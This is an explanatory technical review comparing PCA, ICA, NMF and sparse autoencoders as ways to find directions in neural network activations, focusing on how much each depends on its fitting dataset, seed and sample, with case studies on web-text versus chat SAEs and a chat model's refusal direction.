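# Do PCA, ICA and NMF of neural network activations depend on the dataset as much as sparse autoencoders do?

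## Four ways to fit directions to activations, and how to measure change

A neural network turns its input into successive vectors of numbers. The vector at one layer, for one token of text or one patch of an image, is an activation. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI, an activation has 768 entries. People can seldom interpret a single entry, because each tends to be high in several unrelated contexts. Researchers therefore describe activations with directions, which are vectors in the same space, and measure how much of each direction an activation contains. A useful direction tracks one recognizable thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds only to apostrophes.

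Principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA), nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all compute a set of directions, called a dictionary, from a sample of activations rather than from the network's weights. The inputs that produced those activations are the fitting dataset, and a different fitting dataset can yield different directions from the same network. For example, SAEs trained on web text and on chat transcripts differ in how well they capture the direction behind a chat model's refusals. This dependence on the dataset could come from the sparsity that SAEs impose or from fitting directions to data at all. Comparing SAEs with the three older methods helps to distinguish these explanations.

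All four methods start with a matrix $A$ that has one row for each of $n$ activations and one column for each of $d$ dimensions. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) built such a matrix for every layer of GPT-2 Small. They ran the model over documents from Pile-10k, a small public text collection, and kept the activations at one million randomly chosen token positions, so each matrix has 1,000,000 rows and 768 columns. Image models give larger matrices. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) collected more than 250 million patch activations from one pass of the vision model DINOv2 over ImageNet. Changing the fitting dataset changes the rows of $A$ but not the network.

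### The four objectives

Fel and colleagues write PCA, NMF and the SAE as one problem, approximating $A$ by a product $ZD$, where the rows of $D$ are the $k$ directions and $Z$ holds the amount of each direction in each activation. The methods differ in their constraints on $Z$ and $D$.

PCA uses the covariance matrix $S$ of the activations and picks the unit vector along which they vary most:

$$d_1=\arg\max_{\|d\|=1} d^\top S\,d$$

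Each later component solves the same problem among the vectors at right angles to the earlier ones. The objective measures only variance, so a direction scores well whether the spread comes from a few extreme tokens or from all of them. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, call the resulting variables "defined by the dataset at hand, not a priori". The first $k$ components also give the smallest squared error of any approximation with $k$ directions. Rotating them within the space they span leaves that error unchanged, so only the rule of taking the greatest variance first determines the individual directions.

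ICA begins by whitening: it centres and linearly transforms the activations so that every direction has variance one and different directions are uncorrelated. In the whitened matrix $\tilde A$ PCA would have nothing left to choose between. ICA looks for the rotation $W$ whose scores are least like a bell curve:

$$\max_{WW^\top=I}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G\big((\tilde A W^\top)_{ij}\big)$$

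The function $G$ measures departure from the Gaussian shape. A common choice is essentially a smoothed version of $-|u|$ (Hyvärinen, 2013, *Independent component analysis*). With the variance held at one, a small average $|u|$ means that most scores lie near zero and a few are large, so this form of ICA favors something close to sparsity. Each component has two vectors. One computes the score from an activation, and the other maps the score back into activation space. They generally point in different directions because of the whitening. Liu and Han use the second vector when they compare ICA with SAE decoders.

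NMF allows only addition:

$$\min_{Z\ge 0,\ D\ge 0}\ \|A-ZD\|_F^2$$

NMF can only add its factors, never subtract them, which favors factors that are parts of a whole. Krishnamurthy and d'Aspremont (2012) note in *Convex Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that NMF is NP-hard, whereas PCA takes one routine matrix decomposition. NMF also needs data without negative entries. That includes activations that have just passed through a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, but not those of a transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

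Two relaxations remove this restriction. Semi-NMF, as *A Globally Optimal Analytic Solution for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2025) defines it, keeps the amounts nonnegative and lets the factors take any sign:

$$\min_{Z\ge 0}\ \|A-ZD\|_F^2$$

Convex NMF adds a condition on where the factors may lie. In the account of *Tensor Algebra and its Applications to Data Science and Statistics* (2022), each factor is a weighted average of given points, or atoms. When the atoms are the activations themselves, the problem becomes

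$$\min_{Z\ge 0,\ C\ge 0,\ C\mathbf 1=\mathbf 1}\ \|A-ZCA\|_F^2$$

where each row of $C$ holds the weights of one average. It rewards factors that resemble actual activations, or blends of them, and so ties the dictionary to the fitting dataset by construction.

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. For each activation $a_i$ its encoder computes amounts $z_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}a_i+b_{\text{enc}})$, and its decoder returns the reconstruction $\hat a_i=W_{\text{dec}}z_i+b_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimizes

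$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|a_i-\hat a_i\|_2^2+\alpha\|z_i\|_1\Big)$$

The second term penalizes every unit of activity, so the loss is low when a few directions reconstruct the activation accurately. Each hidden unit is a latent, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Cunningham and colleagues kept their directions at a fixed length because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the amounts and lengthening the vectors. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest amounts. For their main experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 activations and let 64 latents be active at a time. Such a dictionary is overcomplete, with about 21 times as many directions as the space has dimensions.

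| Method | Explicit sparsity penalty | Number of directions | Solution | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | No | At most $d$ | Unique up to sign, unless eigenvalues tie | None |
| ICA | No | At most $d$ | In theory unique up to sign, scale and order; in practice local optima | Yes |
| NMF, semi-NMF, convex NMF | Not in the basic form | Free choice, usually fewer than $d$ | Many in general | Usually |
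| SAE | Yes, as a penalty or a hard limit | Usually many more than $d$ | Many | Yes |

The methods differ less in sparsity than the table suggests, because only PCA has no tendency toward sparse scores. The usual ICA contrast function favours scores near zero, and *Tensor Algebra and its Applications to Data Science and Statistics* notes that the constraints of convex NMF tend to produce zeros in practice. Fel and colleagues also trained semi-NMF and convex NMF with an added $\ell_1$ penalty and more directions than dimensions, two properties that the SAE has and the textbook versions of NMF lack.

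### Why PCA has no seed

A covariance matrix is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix of size $d$ has exactly $d$ real eigenvalues with eigenvectors at right angles to one another. The principal components are those eigenvectors in order of eigenvalue. No step of the calculation needs a random starting point, so two people with the same $A$ get the same directions. Jolliffe and Cadima name two exceptions. Multiplying an eigenvector by −1 gives an equally valid one, so signs are arbitrary. And if two eigenvalues are equal, the data vary equally in every direction of a plane, and any two perpendicular vectors in that plane will serve. (Software that approximates the eigenvectors can bring back a little variation. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, estimated PCA online, from a stream of activations.)

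Exact ties hardly ever occur in real data, but near ties do, and they make components fragile in another way. Suppose two dimensions have variances of 1.01 and 1.00 and no covariance, so that the components lie along the axes. If the covariance rises to 0.05, the first component turns by 42 degrees. Chance alone often produces a covariance of that size in a sample of 400 activations. In a sample of a million, the chance covariance is nearer 0.001, which turns the component by about 6 degrees. So even though PCA can give identical components each time it is run on the same sample, they may vary considerably between samples.

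The remaining methods find their solutions by search. Hyvärinen explains that most ICA algorithms start from a random point and improve the solution step by step, with no guarantee of reaching the best optimum. He shows that the correct answer is unique up to sign, scale and order if the components are independent and non-Gaussian and there are as many of them as dimensions, but the search may still not find it. Most semi-NMF solvers alternate between updating $Z$ and updating $D$, also without a global guarantee, though *A Globally Optimal Analytic Solution for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* proposes a deterministic method. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the variation among SAEs to a non-convex loss function with many local optima.

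### Three sources of variation

Two dictionaries from the same layer of the same network can differ for three reasons. Dataset dependence is the change caused by using a different kind of input, such as chat instead of web text. Seed dependence is the change when only the random start differs. Sampling noise is the change between two random samples of the same kind of input.

To isolate seed dependence, an experimenter has to keep even the order of the data fixed. Paulo and Belrose did this with two SAEs of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained both SAEs on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only 42 percent of the latents in one had a close counterpart in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues also used the same sampling order for 96 SAEs, so only the initialization varied.

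Sampling noise is harder to isolate. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on random portions of a stream of web text and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE type on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2 percent of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 28.9 percent after 50 million. These figures combine the effects of a different sample and far less training data. Comparing SAEs trained on two separate samples of equal size would give a cleaner estimate of sampling noise.

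The same experiment shows the difference between sampling noise and dataset dependence. Random selection left the distribution of activation lengths practically unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues also tried farthest-point sampling, which picks activations far from those already chosen, and at 5 million tokens it raised the average length by 28.8 percent. Although the text was the same, the SAE was trained on a different distribution of activations, which counts as a change of dataset when fitting directions.

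Their theorem makes the distinction sharper. It states that an SAE fitted to a fixed random fraction of the data converges to the same dictionary as one fitted to all of it as the data grow, provided four conditions hold:

- both fits minimize the same underlying objective over the same population of activations;
- the average loss on each sample approaches the loss on that population;
- training approaches the best solution for its sample;
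- the population objective has one best dictionary, apart from the order of its directions.

Seed dependence suggests that the third or fourth condition has failed. Changing the dataset breaks the first condition, and the dictionaries may then remain different however much data is used. Similarly, when PCA has distinct eigenvalues and an exact solver, its sampling noise shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, but its dataset dependence approaches a level set by the difference between the two covariance matrices.

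Dataset dependence therefore has to be measured as the change beyond what different samples and different starts already cause. Let $M_{\text{same}}$ be the average similarity between dictionaries fitted to separate samples of one dataset from different starts, and let $M_{\text{different}}$ be the average when the samples come from two datasets and all else stays alike. Dataset dependence is then $M_{\text{same}}-M_{\text{different}}$. As a hypothetical example, suppose SAEs score 0.55 within a dataset and 0.50 across datasets, while PCA scores 0.98 and 0.60. The SAE looks less stable if we compare only the cross-dataset scores, but changing the dataset lowers its similarity by only 0.05, compared with 0.38 for PCA. A method whose dictionaries already differ between seeds has less similarity left to lose, so any comparison should report both averages as well as the difference.

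Two SAEs that start from identical weights may stay similar for that reason alone. Paulo and Belrose report that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed, and they suspect that good matches between SAEs in that collection depend on that shared seed. A comparison across datasets should either share the starting weights in both arms or vary them in both.

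Hyvärinen made much the same distinctions for ICA a decade before SAEs became popular. He advised resampling the data to test statistical reliability and restarting the algorithm to test what he called computational reliability. He also proposed comparing components across separate datasets, because a component that recurs probably reflects something real.

### Measures of change

Directions come in no fixed order, so one cannot compare the fifth direction of one dictionary with the fifth of another. Matched cosine solves this by pairing them first:

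$$M(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\ \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(d_j,\,d'_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. A value of 1 means the dictionaries are identical. For PCA and ICA, the cosine should ignore sign, since $d$ and $-d$ are the same component. For SAEs and semi-NMF, the sign matters because the amounts cannot be negative, but *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) takes absolute values for SAEs as well.

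Several studies report related measures. One is the mean maximum cosine, which matches each direction to its nearest neighbour even if another direction has already been matched to it, so it can never fall below the mean matched cosine. Paulo and Belrose found little difference between the two in practice. They also count a latent as shared if pairing by encoder vectors and pairing by decoder vectors select the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times. This count depends heavily on the threshold. In the 5-million-token SAE of Ghosh and colleagues, the two pairings agreed on a partner for 66.6 percent of latents and the mean matched cosine of the decoder directions was 0.454, but only 2.2 percent of latents counted as shared.

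Cosines can also be misleadingly high. Even random directions have cosines above zero once an algorithm has picked the best-matching pairs, and a large mean activation shared by all factors can make the factors look alike.

Subspace overlap disregards individual directions and compares the spaces they span. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be orthonormal bases of the two spaces, and let $r$ be the smaller of their dimensions. The singular values of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_r$. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one space and any vector in the other, and each later angle repeats the search at right angles to the vectors already found. A convenient summary is

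$$\text{overlap}=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The overlap runs from 0 for perpendicular spaces to 1 when one space contains the other. *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions* (Ye and Lim, 2014) shows that any distance between equal-sized subspaces that is unchanged by rotating the whole space must be a function of the principal angles between them, so the choice of summary matters little. The number of directions matters more. Two random subspaces of dimension $k$ in $d$ dimensions have an expected overlap of $k/d$, or 0.13 for 100 directions in 768 dimensions. Two dictionaries that each span the whole space overlap completely whatever their directions, so the measure is uninformative for a full set of principal components and for most SAEs. It is informative for the leading components or a chosen subset of latents.

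The two measures can disagree completely. In a space of four dimensions, let one dictionary consist of the coordinate axes and the other of these vectors:

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Every vector in the second dictionary has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis. The best pairing gives a matched cosine of 0.5, and no pair reaches the 0.7 threshold, so no directions would count as shared. But both dictionaries span the same four dimensions, so all principal angles are zero and the overlap is 1. The same construction in sixteen dimensions lowers the matched cosine to 0.25 and leaves the overlap at 1.

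Something similar happens in trained SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues took the latents that almost never reappeared under another seed and measured how much of their squared length lay in the leading subspace of the corresponding latents from a different run. The subspace from one seed approximated those from the others well. They also built an artificial case in 32 dimensions with 100 known directions, 20 of them confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This evidence shows that crowding directions into a small subspace is enough to produce unstable latents, but not that it accounts for all of them.

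The third measure asks whether a dictionary still works on inputs it was not fitted to. For a dictionary fitted to dataset $P$ and tested on dataset $Q$, the variance explained is

$$\mathrm{EV}_{P\to Q}=1-\frac{\mathbb E_Q\|a-\hat a_P\|^2}{\mathbb E_Q\|a-\bar a_Q\|^2}$$

where $\hat a_P$ is the reconstruction and $\bar a_Q$ the mean activation on $Q$. The natural yardstick is $\mathrm{EV}_{Q\to Q}$, the score of a dictionary of the same size fitted to $Q$ itself. This measure bears on use more directly than the other two, but it can hide large changes in the directions. In the four-dimensional example, either dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly if the amounts may take any sign. With nonnegative amounts, as in an SAE or semi-NMF, the coordinate axes can rebuild only activations without negative entries, so two dictionaries with complete overlap may still perform differently.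 An SAE also brings along its encoder, and a poor score on $Q$ may reflect an encoder that misjudges the amounts while the directions themselves remain adequate.

### What a comparison could establish

If PCA, ICA and NMF change as much as SAEs when the fitting dataset changes, beyond what their own seed dependence and sampling noise explain, then sparsity is not needed to explain the change, since any basis fitted to different activations would change. PCA is the clearest test because it has no sparsity penalty and no random initialization. If PCA changes less than SAEs, the cause is harder to identify, because the difference could come from the SAE's sparsity, its dictionary size or its dependence on random initialization.

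## Sparse autoencoders trained on web text and on chat

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (November 2024), compares two SAEs trained on activations from the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. For one SAE, the activations came from running the model on the Pile, a large collection of web text and other documents. For the other, they came from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and used 400 million training tokens and the same ReLU design and settings. The names "Pile SAE" and "chat SAE" refer only to the text, since the network was the same for both.

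Qwen takes input in a fixed format, with special markers around the user's message and the model's reply. Kissane and colleagues put both datasets into this format, treating each Pile document as a user's message with no reply yet. Both datasets therefore contained the markers. But in the Pile SAE's training data, the markers mostly surrounded documents rather than requests, and the study's main test uses activations from the end of a request.

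### Reconstruction on the other dataset

Each SAE explained more variance on the kind of text it was trained on. The figures below are averages over 20 passages of 2,048 tokens. The last column gives the rise in the model's next-token prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

| SAE trained on | Tested on | Variance explained | Active latents per token | Added prediction loss |
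|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.16% | 57 | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75.42% | 75 | 0.502 |
| Pile | Pile | 80.81% | 63 | 0.280 |
| Chat | Pile | 74.15% | 71 | 0.616 |

On chat, the Pile SAE explained 5.7 percentage points less variance than the chat SAE, leaving 30 percent more unexplained. On the Pile, the chat SAE explained 6.7 points less than the Pile SAE, leaving 35 percent more unexplained. In both cases the SAE trained on the other dataset activated more latents per token, which usually makes reconstruction easier, so the gap would probably be larger at equal sparsity.

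These figures come from one SAE per dataset, but a lucky random initialization cannot easily explain them. It should have made an SAE better on both datasets, but each SAE did better only on the dataset it was trained on. The figures give little information about how much the directions differ between the two SAEs, and Kissane and colleagues did not match the directions in one dictionary to those in the other.

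### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Their main test concerns one direction with a known role. Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses a request. To compute it, a researcher runs the model on harmful and harmless instructions, records the activation at the last position before the reply, and subtracts one average from the other:

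$$r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{\text{harmful}}-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{\text{harmless}}$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, such as the format and the position in the text, and leaves the average difference between a harmful and a harmless request. Kissane and colleagues used 64 pairs of instructions. The calculation involves neither an SAE nor sparsity, so $r$ is an independent standard for judging both dictionaries. It is still an estimate from a sample, so other instructions would change it somewhat.

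They then repeated the subtraction with each SAE's reconstructions in place of the activations. The decoder is linear and its bias cancels, which leaves

$$\hat r=W_{\text{dec}}\big(\bar z^{\text{harmful}}-\bar z^{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

where $\bar z$ holds the average amount of each latent. The rebuilt direction is thus a weighted sum of SAE directions, and each weight shows how much more strongly a latent fires on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The chat SAE's version had a clearly higher cosine similarity to $r$ and a smaller error relative to the length of $r$.

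A good reconstruction could still use hundreds of latents. To test for this, they ranked the latents by absolute weight, kept the top $k$, and refit the weights to $r$ by linear regression. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to outperform a single latent from the chat SAE.

For one latent with unit direction $d$, the smallest possible relative squared error is $1-\cos^2(r,d)$. The chat SAE's result at $k=1$ therefore means that one of its directions lies at a fairly small angle to the refusal direction. The count of 32 Pile latents is less exact. The ranking selects latents by how their activity differs rather than by how well they fit $r$ together, so a better-chosen set might be smaller. The Pile dictionary has 32 directions for each of the 1,024 dimensions of the activation space, so a large enough set could rebuild $r$ exactly, but no small set describes it well.

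The most heavily weighted latents also differ in meaning. The top two in the chat SAE fire on the chat format's markers at the end of harmful requests, and the third fires on the same markers after harmless ones. In the Pile SAE, the top latent often fires at the end of a model's reply, and the second fires on line breaks, frequently in text about chemistry. The third fires on the markers after harmless instructions, as the third chat latent does. The two dictionaries may therefore share at least one relevant latent, although the authors call their interpretations of the latents shallow. The Pile latent closest to $r$ fires on harmful words such as "bomb" wherever they occur, which is a broader concept than a harmful request.

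Kissane and colleagues also trained an SAE on the users' instructions alone, without the chatbots' replies. This data contained examples relevant to refusal, and the SAE reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE did, even though it was trained on only 100 million tokens, a quarter as many.

### Changing the network instead of the dataset

Kissane and colleagues also trained two SAEs on the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, from before its chat training. They trained one on each dataset, with the same tokens and settings, then tested them on the chat model's refusal direction. For this direction, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed it better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile, and its closest single latent was also better aligned.

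The result is also a partial replication, since a second SAE trained on chat text beat the Pile SAE. But the two networks were already known to be similar. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, an earlier paper by the same group, found that SAEs trained on one version reconstruct the other's activations well for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, though not for Gemma v1 2B. In a model that chat training had changed more, the choice of network might matter more than the choice of text.

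Larger models show a similar ordering for reconstruction. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using 2 billion tokens of web text. Running these SAEs on chat text instead of web text raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent. Part of the 5 percent could arise because chat text is harder for any SAE to reconstruct, so their comparison with SAEs trained on the chat models and chat text is more useful. In that comparison, the web-text SAEs were about 9 percent worse in total, even though the chat SAEs had been trained on a quarter as many tokens.

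The Qwen2.5 SAEs lost very little reconstruction quality at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' own training data. That could explain why changing the network had little effect, but it explains less well why changing the text also had little effect, because these SAEs, too, were trained only on web text. Dataset dependence, at least as measured by reconstruction, may therefore vary between networks.

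### Rare concepts and limited dictionaries

Kissane and colleagues attribute their result to frequency. Harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than harmful text in general, and they suggest that such a rare concept doesn't justify using one of about 32,000 latents. They draw on Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that a concept's frequency in the training data largely determines whether an SAE represents it. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, recount an example from that work in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60 percent of them.

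A rough calculation shows how the mechanism works. Let $p_j$ be the share of tokens on which concept $j$ occurs, and let $g_j$ be the average training loss that a dedicated latent would save on such a token. The latent's total value is then

$$v_j\approx p_j\,g_j$$

and a dictionary with $m$ latents will tend to cover the $m$ concepts with the highest values. If a latent for harmful requests saved ten times as much loss per token as one for chemistry, but was useful a thousand times less often, it would be worth only a hundredth as much. Moving from web text to chat raises $p_j$ for requests and leaves the network unchanged. (The calculation is only approximate, because the saving from one latent depends on which others the dictionary already has.)

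Some evidence supports the role of $p_j$ more directly. Kissane and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Bricken and colleagues that adding synthetic text about bioweapons to an SAE's training mix gave it more latents on that subject. The rest of the mix stayed in place, so the topic's frequency is the most likely cause.

The account so far applies to any method with a limited number of directions, sparse or not, because such a method has to leave something out. What PCA leaves out also depends on how often a concept occurs. A concept that adds a vector of length $s$ to a share $p$ of the activations contributes variance $p(1-p)s^2$ along its direction. When $p$ is small, this is nearly proportional to $p$, so PCA limited to its leading components would tend to lose rare concepts as well.

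But sparsity helps create the shortage of latents. If an SAE could activate any number of latents without penalty, 1,024 independent directions would reconstruct every activation perfectly, and it would not need a separate direction for harmful requests. With a sparsity penalty, separate directions are useful because they let the SAE describe an activation with fewer active latents. A network may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so even 32,768 latents can be too few to give each concept its own.

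Spare capacity may also make an SAE depend on its dataset. A reader of *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* asked what would happen with a very narrow dataset, such as refusals alone. One of the authors guessed that the SAE would use its surplus latents for niche combinations of concepts, since this reduces the sparsity loss. If so, a narrow dataset would yield different directions even though the dictionary had room for every concept in the dataset.

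An SAE can also lose concepts when too few latents can be active at once, even if its dictionary is large enough. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, includes a test on artificial data with 40 known directions in 8 dimensions, with 8 directions active at a time. The SAE had 40 latents, one for each direction. It merged or ignored some of the true directions when it could activate fewer than 8 latents, and tended to learn near-duplicates when it could activate more.

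If capacity is the problem, widening the Pile SAE while holding the number of active latents fixed should eventually produce a clean refusal latent. If the penalty is the problem instead, changing it at a fixed width should affect whether one appears. Kissane and colleagues proposed testing the effect of width with public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which have up to a million latents, but left this for later work.

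Later studies are only suggestive. Galichin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the refusal direction of Gemma-2-2B from the latents of one of their web-text SAEs, which had twice as many latents as the Pile SAE and five times as much training data. The latent they ranked highest reached a cosine of 0.10, and 64 latents together reached 0.51. Doubling the width was evidently not enough to reconstruct the direction closely. But this SAE was trained on the base model rather than the chat model, and the regression allowed only nonnegative weights, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for Qwen.

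A much wider SAE seems to have done better on another chat behaviour. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents, then applied it to chat conversations. Galichin and colleagues cite the work for finding latents that correspond to a "misaligned persona". An SAE trained on general text can thus contain concepts that matter in chat. It is unclear how much of this success came from width without a narrower SAE trained on the same tokens for comparison.

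### SAEs for a single domain

If an SAE has too few latents to represent every feature in its training text, one remedy is to train it on less varied text. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than SAEs from Gemma Scope. They also had latents for subjects such as infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while many of the Gemma Scope latents active on medical text tracked general features such as the word "often".

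O'Neill and his co-authors also tested how well a linear map could predict each SAE's reconstruction error from the original activation. The map predicted more of the error for the Gemma Scope SAEs than for the medical SAEs. They interpret the predictable part as directions that the Gemma Scope SAEs never learned, which fits the capacity account.

However, their design cannot separate the effect of capacity from that of sparsity, because in the larger model they raised the target number of active latents from 20 to about 650 while also increasing the width. The comparison also changes more than the text, because another team trained Gemma Scope. The matched pair of Qwen SAEs gives cleaner evidence that the dataset has an effect, although on a much smaller model.

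How text is fed to the network can also matter. SAE training usually packs unrelated texts into blocks of fixed length, so the model's attention can leak from one text into the next. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) processed the training examples for chat models one at a time. On a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, 21.1 percent of the resulting latents counted as high-quality, compared with 7.0 and 10.2 percent for two baseline methods. Packing the same text differently changes the fitting dataset, much as farthest-point sampling does.

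Narrow training also has drawbacks. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tests SAEs for GPT-2 Small on words with several meanings. SAEs trained on text from the same domain as the test had higher precision but lower recall than those trained on general web text. The difference in recall held at all three dictionary sizes, from 32 to 128 times the number of activation dimensions.

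Fine-tuning an existing SAE takes less compute than training a new one. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, an SAE for the base version of Mistral-7B became competitive with one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens after fine-tuning on only 5 million chat activations. *Domain specific SAEs* compares methods on Gemma 2B and finds that fine-tuning a general SAE and training one directly on the domain best preserved the model's performance on that domain. Modest fine-tuning therefore recovers much of the reconstruction quality lost when the domain changes, though neither result shows how much the SAE's directions changed.

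Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages from SAE latents. This worked less well than using simple linear classifiers on the raw activations, which were nearly perfect, including on new kinds of attack. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap, so mismatched training data apparently explains only part of the SAEs' shortfall on this task.

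### Comparing the directions themselves

These results measure what the dictionaries can do, but not how many of their directions change with the dataset, or whether more change than would between two runs on the same text. Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE per dataset and name the lack of repeated seeds as a limitation. This weakens the refusal test more than the reconstruction scores, because Paulo and Belrose found that individual latents often don't reappear when an SAE is trained on the same data with a different seed.

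*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a post of February 2025, supplies a direct comparison for GPT-2 Small. Its author trained TopK SAEs on several text collections and counted a latent as matched if the cosine with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary passed a threshold. The results for SAEs with 12,288 latents were:

| What differed | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Seed only, on OpenWebText | 54.9% |
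| Seed only, on TinyStories | 55.7% |
| Pile and RedPajama | 29.5% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.6% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15.5% |
| TinyStories and Pile | 11.5% |
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6.2% |

TinyStories consists of simple synthetic stories, and the other collections come largely from the web. The share of matched latents was at least 25 percentage points lower when the text changed than when the seed changed. The drop was largest for TinyStories, but it also occurred between two broad web collections. Dataset dependence in SAEs is therefore not limited to chat or refusals.

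Two features of the design affect the size of this gap, in opposite directions. The SAEs trained on different collections started from the same weights because they shared a seed, which probably made them more alike. The SAEs with different seeds were trained on the same collection, so their differences may include little sampling noise. The matching also let several latents share a neighbour, which the author acknowledges may inflate the percentages.

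Changing the sparsity level also changed the directions. When the number of active latents rose from 16 to 64 on the same text, 42.8 percent of latents matched on OpenWebText and 33.1 percent on TinyStories. This changed the latents more than a new seed did, but less than any change of text. Finding out whether a less sparse SAE would depend less on its dataset would require repeating the comparison of text collections at several sparsity levels.

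Even the baseline, how closely two SAEs match when only their seeds differ, can depend on the training text. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs are unstable partly because outside datasets contain material that the network never learned to handle. So they had each model generate text for training its SAEs, given only the marker that opens a document. For each dataset, they trained two SAEs with different seeds and counted the latents whose one-to-one match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

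The prediction held against instruction datasets, which were unfamiliar to the Pythia models tested. For Pythia 2.8B, autoencoders trained from the two seeds shared 29 percent of their latents on the model's own text, 22 percent on each of two instruction datasets and 13 percent on a third, FLAN. For Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text had a clear advantage only over FLAN, with 71 percent shared on its own text and on the other two instruction datasets, and 61 percent on FLAN. For both models, text from a sibling model gave lower agreement than the model's own text.

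The prediction mostly failed when self-written text was compared with web text. Across five models from the GPT-2, Llama and Gemma families, self-written text always gave lower agreement than the Pile, and it gave higher agreement than FineWeb, another web collection, only in GPT-2. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned. Self-written text did have an advantage in five of seven models, where fewer latents fired frequently on random strings of tokens.

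*FaithfulSAE* measures seed dependence but does not compare directions across datasets. It does show that a seed baseline from one dataset is not enough. If two seeds share 29 percent of latents on one dataset and 13 percent on another, a 13 percent overlap between the datasets would look like a strong dataset effect against the first baseline and like no effect against the second. A dataset the model writes itself is still a dataset the SAE is fitted to, and only a limited sample of what the model could write.

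Ghosh and colleagues found that an SAE's directions also depend on the amount of training data, and keep changing long after reconstruction has stabilized. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the kind of SAE used in the Qwen study, after 5 million training tokens 28 percent of latents closely matched those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million. After 50 million, 47 percent did. Pairs with weaker matches could have quite different meanings. In one, the latent from the SAE trained on less data responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

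The Qwen SAEs were trained on 400 million tokens each, close to that reference, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the difference between them. A shortage is a bigger concern for the medical SAEs, which were trained on about 50 million tokens, and for *FaithfulSAE*, which mostly used 100 million. The directions those SAEs learned might still have shifted with more text of the same kind.

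Ghosh and colleagues also give no baseline match rate for SAEs that differ only in their random seed. In two of their three published examples, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, such as latent 2782 with latent 2782. This is unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of latents, which suggests that the SAEs had the same initial weights. If so, SAEs with different initial weights would probably have matched even less.

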